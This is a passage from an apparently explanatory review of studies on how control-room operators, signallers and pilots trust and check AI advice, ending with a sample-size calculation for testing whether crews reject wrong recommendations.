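Amazu and colleagues recommend that the AI withhold its suggestions at first, and that operators use their own judgement and call on the AI if they cannot resolve the fault. This could protect operators' understanding of the plant, but they could lose much of the benefit measured in the experiment, which came from acting early. A compromise would be to announce the fault at once but show the steps for resolving it only when the operator asks.

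Eye tracking showed that some people looked only at the AI's advice on the screen, others looked only at the procedures, and a few used the procedures to check the advice. Abbas and colleagues examined a subset more closely and found that those who knew the industry better tended to prefer the procedures, while those with the least experience favoured the AI. Across a wider set of participants, though, people who rated themselves as more familiar with control rooms used the AI's suggestions more. Both patterns rest on self-ratings by people who were mostly students, so neither is a good basis for predicting how professional operators would behave.

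People who reported more trust in the AI also reacted faster. The researchers treated the AI's advice as the best available action and planted no wrong recommendations, so trusting it was always right. Someone with calibrated trust could therefore score no better than someone who would have accepted any advice. The causal direction is also uncertain, because people may have trusted the AI more after it helped them act quickly.

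### Practitioners and their own tools

Studies of tools built for real control rooms have more relevant participants, but usually very few. The 2022 test of the grid adviser ACAT had one participant, and the eight operators who tried GridOptions at TenneT had no poor advice to detect.

In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed experienced rail signallers working with automation already in service. They watched signallers at four signalling centres for 90 minutes, recorded how they divided their time, and compared this behaviour with their answers to a trust questionnaire. Signallers behaved quite differently from one another even when conditions at their workstations were similar, and how often they intervened was related to some aspects of their trust. Understanding the automation was the strongest aspect of trust among the signallers, whereas laboratory studies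 had generally found a system's reliability and competence to matter most.

This is a reason to take explanations seriously, even though they have done little in student experiments to help people catch errors. A signaller who works with the same system for years can learn where it tends to go wrong, which a two-hour session does not allow. But the study observed ordinary work without planted errors, so it cannot show whether signallers who understood the automation better also caught more of its mistakes.

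Expertise alone may not stop operators from following wrong advice, since many pilots followed it in the experiments on icing and on diversions to Hanover. These results may not apply to control rooms, though, because a pilot choosing an airport does not work in a room full of other operators.

### How many crews a test of wrong advice would need

A direct test in a control-room simulator would need a lot of data. Suppose crews reject 60% of wrong recommendations with a plain display and 75% with a better one. If eight crews use each display and each crew meets three wrong recommendations, the researchers have 24 decisions per display. The 95% margin of error on the difference is then about 26 percentage points, so they could easily miss the 15-point improvement.

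To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, they would need about 150 wrong recommendations per display. At three per crew, that means 50 crews for each display, or 100 in all. This calculation treats every decision as independent, but decisions by the same crew are probably similar, which would raise the number of crews needed. Letting every crew use both displays would halve the number of crews but double the time each spends in the simulator.

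Planting more errors per crew would reduce the number of crews needed, but the crews would soon learn to distrust the AI. At an error rate of 1%, each crew would have to work about 30 shifts to encounter even three errors.

A cheaper study could have students compare many displays first, then test only the best two or three with trained crews. Each crew would face one or two carefully chosen errors, such as an outdated limit, during an otherwise normal day. With so few errors, the researchers could not estimate the correct rejection rate precisely, but they could record what the crew looked at, whom they asked and whether anybody mentioned the missing fact.
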